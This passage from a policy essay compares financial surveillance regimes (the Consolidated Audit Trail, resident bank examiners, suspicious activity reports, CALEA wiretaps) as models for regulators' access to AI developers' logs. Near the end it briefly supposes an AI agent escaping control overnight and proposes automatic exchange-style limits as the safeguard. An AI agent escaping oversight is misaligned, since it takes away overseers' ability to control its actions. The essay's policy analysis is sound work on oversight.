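The SEC's final rule, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), drops the requirement. It also forbids the exchanges and FINRA from demanding data before 8 a.m. on the next trading day, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*. The commissioners approved the rule three to two, and the dissenters objected to the changes from the original proposal (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Adopts Rule for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012)).

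Regulators wait longer than "next-day reporting" suggests. The CAT's governing plan sets this timetable for an order placed on a Monday, if there are no holidays:

- by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, companies report it
- by noon on Tuesday, the CAT's operator tells them about errors
- by 8 a.m. on Wednesday, regulators can see the raw data
- by 8 a.m. on Thursday, companies send corrections
- by 8 a.m. the following Tuesday, regulators can see the corrected, linked records

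A live feed would deliver the data before anyone had checked it. In September 2025 the SEC moved further from real time when it let the exchanges save money by relaxing the deadlines for linking orders.

Supporters of live access to AI logs could reply that the SEC's cost problem would not arise with AI developers, because the SEC's rule covers many brokers, often with old systems, whereas a few frontier developers already log everything in one place. That is true, but the SEC investigates with data that is days old, even though machines in the industry it regulates can do serious damage in seconds.

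It can do this partly because the exchanges respond to emergencies themselves. Their systems automatically pause trading in a stock whose price moves too far too fast, and halt the whole market if a leading share index falls by 7 percent in a day. The market-wide halt was triggered four times in March 2020. These systems work without anyone at the SEC watching a feed. An AI law could similarly require developers to suspend an agent automatically when it shows defined signs of an attack, and let the regulator examine the records afterwards.

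### How the names came out of the database

The original plan would have stored investors' personal details alongside their trades. In 2020 the SEC excused the exchanges from collecting Social Security numbers, dates of birth and individuals' account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for Americans' names, addresses and years of birth. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal details they had collected.

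Regulators can still find out who placed an order, but they have to ask the broker, which normally has ten business days to answer. Separating the names from the continuous flow of data is a good model for AI logs. Its weakness is that no judge or other outsider checks the regulator's request.

The separate channel also needs protection. An industry group told the SEC that a reply to one electronic blue-sheet request could contain hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. If that is right, removing names from the CAT has moved some of the risk to an older and possibly less secure system.

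The SEC's own security lapses have made critics of the CAT more determined. In 2016 hackers broke into the agency's system for company filings and obtained corporate news before publication. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor* (Randall, 2026) describes how the American Securities Association, a trade group, used an internal investigation of leaked case files to press for removing retail investors' data from the CAT. Neither incident was a theft from the CAT, but both involved an agency that can search it.

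### Who pays for the CAT and who controls it

The exchanges reported in July 2024 that the CAT was fully working, twelve years after the SEC ordered them to build it. In 2016 the SEC estimated the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, over four times as much. Successive cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. These figures cover the central database but not what each broker spends on reporting to it.

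Much of the increase came from heavier trading. Options price quotes on a typical day rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. An AI regulator should expect similar growth, because agents can multiply log entries even if the number of users stays the same.

Governance was probably another cause. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT, so a company that owns several exchanges has several votes. FINRA complained that four such groups held 21 of the 27 votes and could impose costs on everyone else. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding plan that let exchanges pass their share to brokers. A federal appeals court struck down the plan in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not justified this provision, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The court delayed its ruling from taking effect to give the SEC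 time for an economic analysis (Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025)).

In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary replacement that splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Within about a week, the American Securities Association and others had challenged that too. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to create the CAT at all. The judge has repeatedly paused that case at the SEC's request, most recently until July 2026.

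On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the CAT. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or a company it chose, and Congress would fund the system (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, and the SEC has not said when it will make a final decision. The SEC chair expects the transition will probably last until late 2027, according to Markets Media's *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should Be Made to CAT*.

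The industry largely supports the SEC taking control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists FINRA, Nasdaq and the trading firm Citadel among those that had supported funding from Congress. SIFMA, the main securities trade group, blames the current arrangement for "insular decision making" and overspending in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to secure the money before it takes control (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026)).

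Investors would probably still pay, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which in practice pass them on. But the SEC would have to justify the amount to Congress every year. The same arrangement would suit an AI regulator, which could charge developers for the system but could not spend whatever it liked. The CAT's history is also a reason not to let developers run a shared log database through the industry body they have proposed, unless users and smaller companies had a real say in it.

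### Examiners who work inside banks

Regulators assign a permanent team of examiners to each of the largest American banks, and some examiners work in the bank's offices. Federal law lets examiners of national banks make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank". They can question staff and read loan files, internal audits and board minutes without a warrant or a suspected violation. The banks pay for the examinations through fees.

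Examiners learn how a company works from the inside, so they know which records to request. They can also check managers' statements against the records. But even examiners with long experience of a bank can miss a problem or fail to act on it. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that about 110 federal examiners were based at JPMorgan Chase, yet none worked in the office whose trades lost the bank about $6 billion that year.

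In the more troubling case of Wells Fargo, staff opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, later reviewed its own work and found that its examiners had known in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices. The examiners raised the complaints with a senior executive, who said the bank's culture encouraged them. The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners had pursued the matter further, and the regulator did not penalise the bank until 2016. A live feed of account openings would have made little difference, because the examiners had not followed up the warning they already had.

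Examiners' knowledge is also valuable to intruders. In 2025 the same regulator disclosed that hackers had been reading its officials' emails, some of which contained sensitive information about banks' finances. The hackers had apparently had access for more than a year.

An AI law would need stricter limits on sharing records with law enforcement than those that protect bank customers. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 generally requires an agency that shares a customer's records with another agency to certify why they are relevant and to notify the customer. But a bank regulator can send records to the Justice Department without notifying the customer or getting a judge's approval if a senior official certifies that they may be relevant to a federal crime.

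### Suspicious activity reports

Banks also have to watch their customers for the government. If a bank has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime, it must normally file a suspicious activity report within 30 days of noticing the transaction, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. It must also telephone the police if the matter is urgent. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for reporting. Reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database many police agencies can search without a warrant.

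FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, collected figures from 19 institutions for 2017. Their monitoring produced about 16 million alerts, from which they filed roughly 640,000 reports. Among the banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4 percent of reports led to one.

The banks therefore dismissed about 24 of every 25 alerts before the government saw them. This screening is the model's main attraction for AI, where a detector would produce mostly false alarms. The low follow-up rate suggests that many of the remaining reports were of little use. However, the figures come from banks that want lighter duties, and they omit investigators who find a report in the database and never contact the bank.

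The tax authority's criminal investigators report more favourable figures. In more than four-fifths of the cases they recommended for prosecution in the early 2020s, the main suspect appeared in a suspicious activity report or a similar filing. But these are financial crimes, in which such filings are common, and an investigator may have found the filing only after opening the case.

Banks have a strong reason to report too much, since regulators punish them for missing a crime but rarely for reporting an innocent customer. They can also avoid filing reports by not monitoring transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to offences that included failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had left 92 percent of its transactions by volume, worth $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring over six years. If AI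 companies had a duty to report dangerous users, inspectors would need to check what the companies' classifiers cover as well as what they flag.

A Treasury official also leaked more than 2,000 reports from FinCEN's database to BuzzFeed News, which published its findings in 2020. The reports exposed serious failures by banks, but they also named customers who had not been charged with anything.

### CALEA and the three financial models compared

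| | CALEA wiretap | Consolidated Audit Trail | Bank examiners | Suspicious activity reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | One subscriber | Every order for US stocks and options | The bank | Customers the bank suspects |
| Timing | Live | Raw data in about two days, linked data in about six | Continuous supervision, with records on request | Usually within 30 days |
| Content | Calls, data about calls, or both | Order details and a customer code | Almost any bank record | Names, transactions and the bank's explanation |
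| Approver | A judge, then a carrier employee | No outsider for each search | No outsider | The bank decides what to report |
| Payer | Government for many older switches, carriers for newer ones, police for each tap | Exchanges and brokers, though the SEC has proposed funding from Congress | Banks, through fees | Banks |
| Known failures | Late compliance, thefts of wiretap material | Twelve years to complete, heavy overspending, an unlawful funding plan | Missed or neglected warnings, hacked emails | Too many reports, gaps in monitoring, a large leak |

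### Which form suits which AI concern

Resident examiners are the best model for checking whether a developer's safeguards work. They could inspect classifiers, compare incident reports with internal records and study how employees use unreleased models, which a feed of customers' chats would not show. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed teams of this kind. They would need less access to customers than bank examiners have, and a judge would have to approve any plan to read a sample of conversations. Managers should have to respond to serious findings by a fixed date, and an official outside the team should review any that remain unresolved, because the Wells Fargo examiners had the information they needed but did not follow up.

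AI companies could report dangerous users much as banks report suspicious activity. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI applied its own threshold for telling the police. A law could set that threshold instead and let examiners review decisions not to report. It should cover only a short list of dangers, such as planned killings and attempts to make weapons of mass destruction. Companies would have to report within hours, since the 30 days banks get is far too long when someone may be about to act.

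Some people may divide a dangerous project among several AI services so that no company sees all of it. Something like the CAT would be most useful for detecting this. For each flagged exchange, developers could report a coded account number, the time and the type of danger, without any of the text. The regulator could then look for the same code at different companies.

A code that links each person's accounts would be harder to use for AI services than for brokers. Brokers must verify their customers' identities, so a tax number can link one person's accounts. Many AI services ask for little more than an email address, and someone who wants to avoid detection can easily create several accounts. Checking everyone's identity would make the code work, but it would also end anonymous use for people with good reasons to want it. Developers could instead compare payment details and network addresses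 for flagged accounts only, which would catch fewer people but leave other users unaffected.

None of the financial models gives officials a live view, so none would satisfy someone worried about an agent escaping overnight. Automatic limits like those on stock exchanges would address that risk better than a live feed, as long as the regulator tested them regularly.

### Where finance is a poor match

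Banks and brokers need a licence or registration to operate, and they accept inspection as part of the business. The government also insures bank deposits, so it has money at stake if a bank fails. AI developers have no equivalent licence or government guarantee, so they have stronger grounds for resisting inspectors than banks do.

Financial reporting also depends on the assumptions about customers' privacy in *Miller* and *Shultz*. After *Chatrie*, a regulator cannot safely assume that courts would treat chatbot users like bank customers.

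The biggest difference is that AI conversations can contain personal details in the text itself. Without the buyer's name, a record of an order for 500 shares reveals little about the buyer, although a long trading history might still identify them. A person asking a chatbot for help may mention their employer, illness and children's names in a single message. Removing the account name would leave those details in place, and software that tries to delete them will miss some. The SEC decided that names and addresses were too sensitive to keep with trading records, so an AI regulator that followed its example would have to leave the text of conversations out of any continuous feed.
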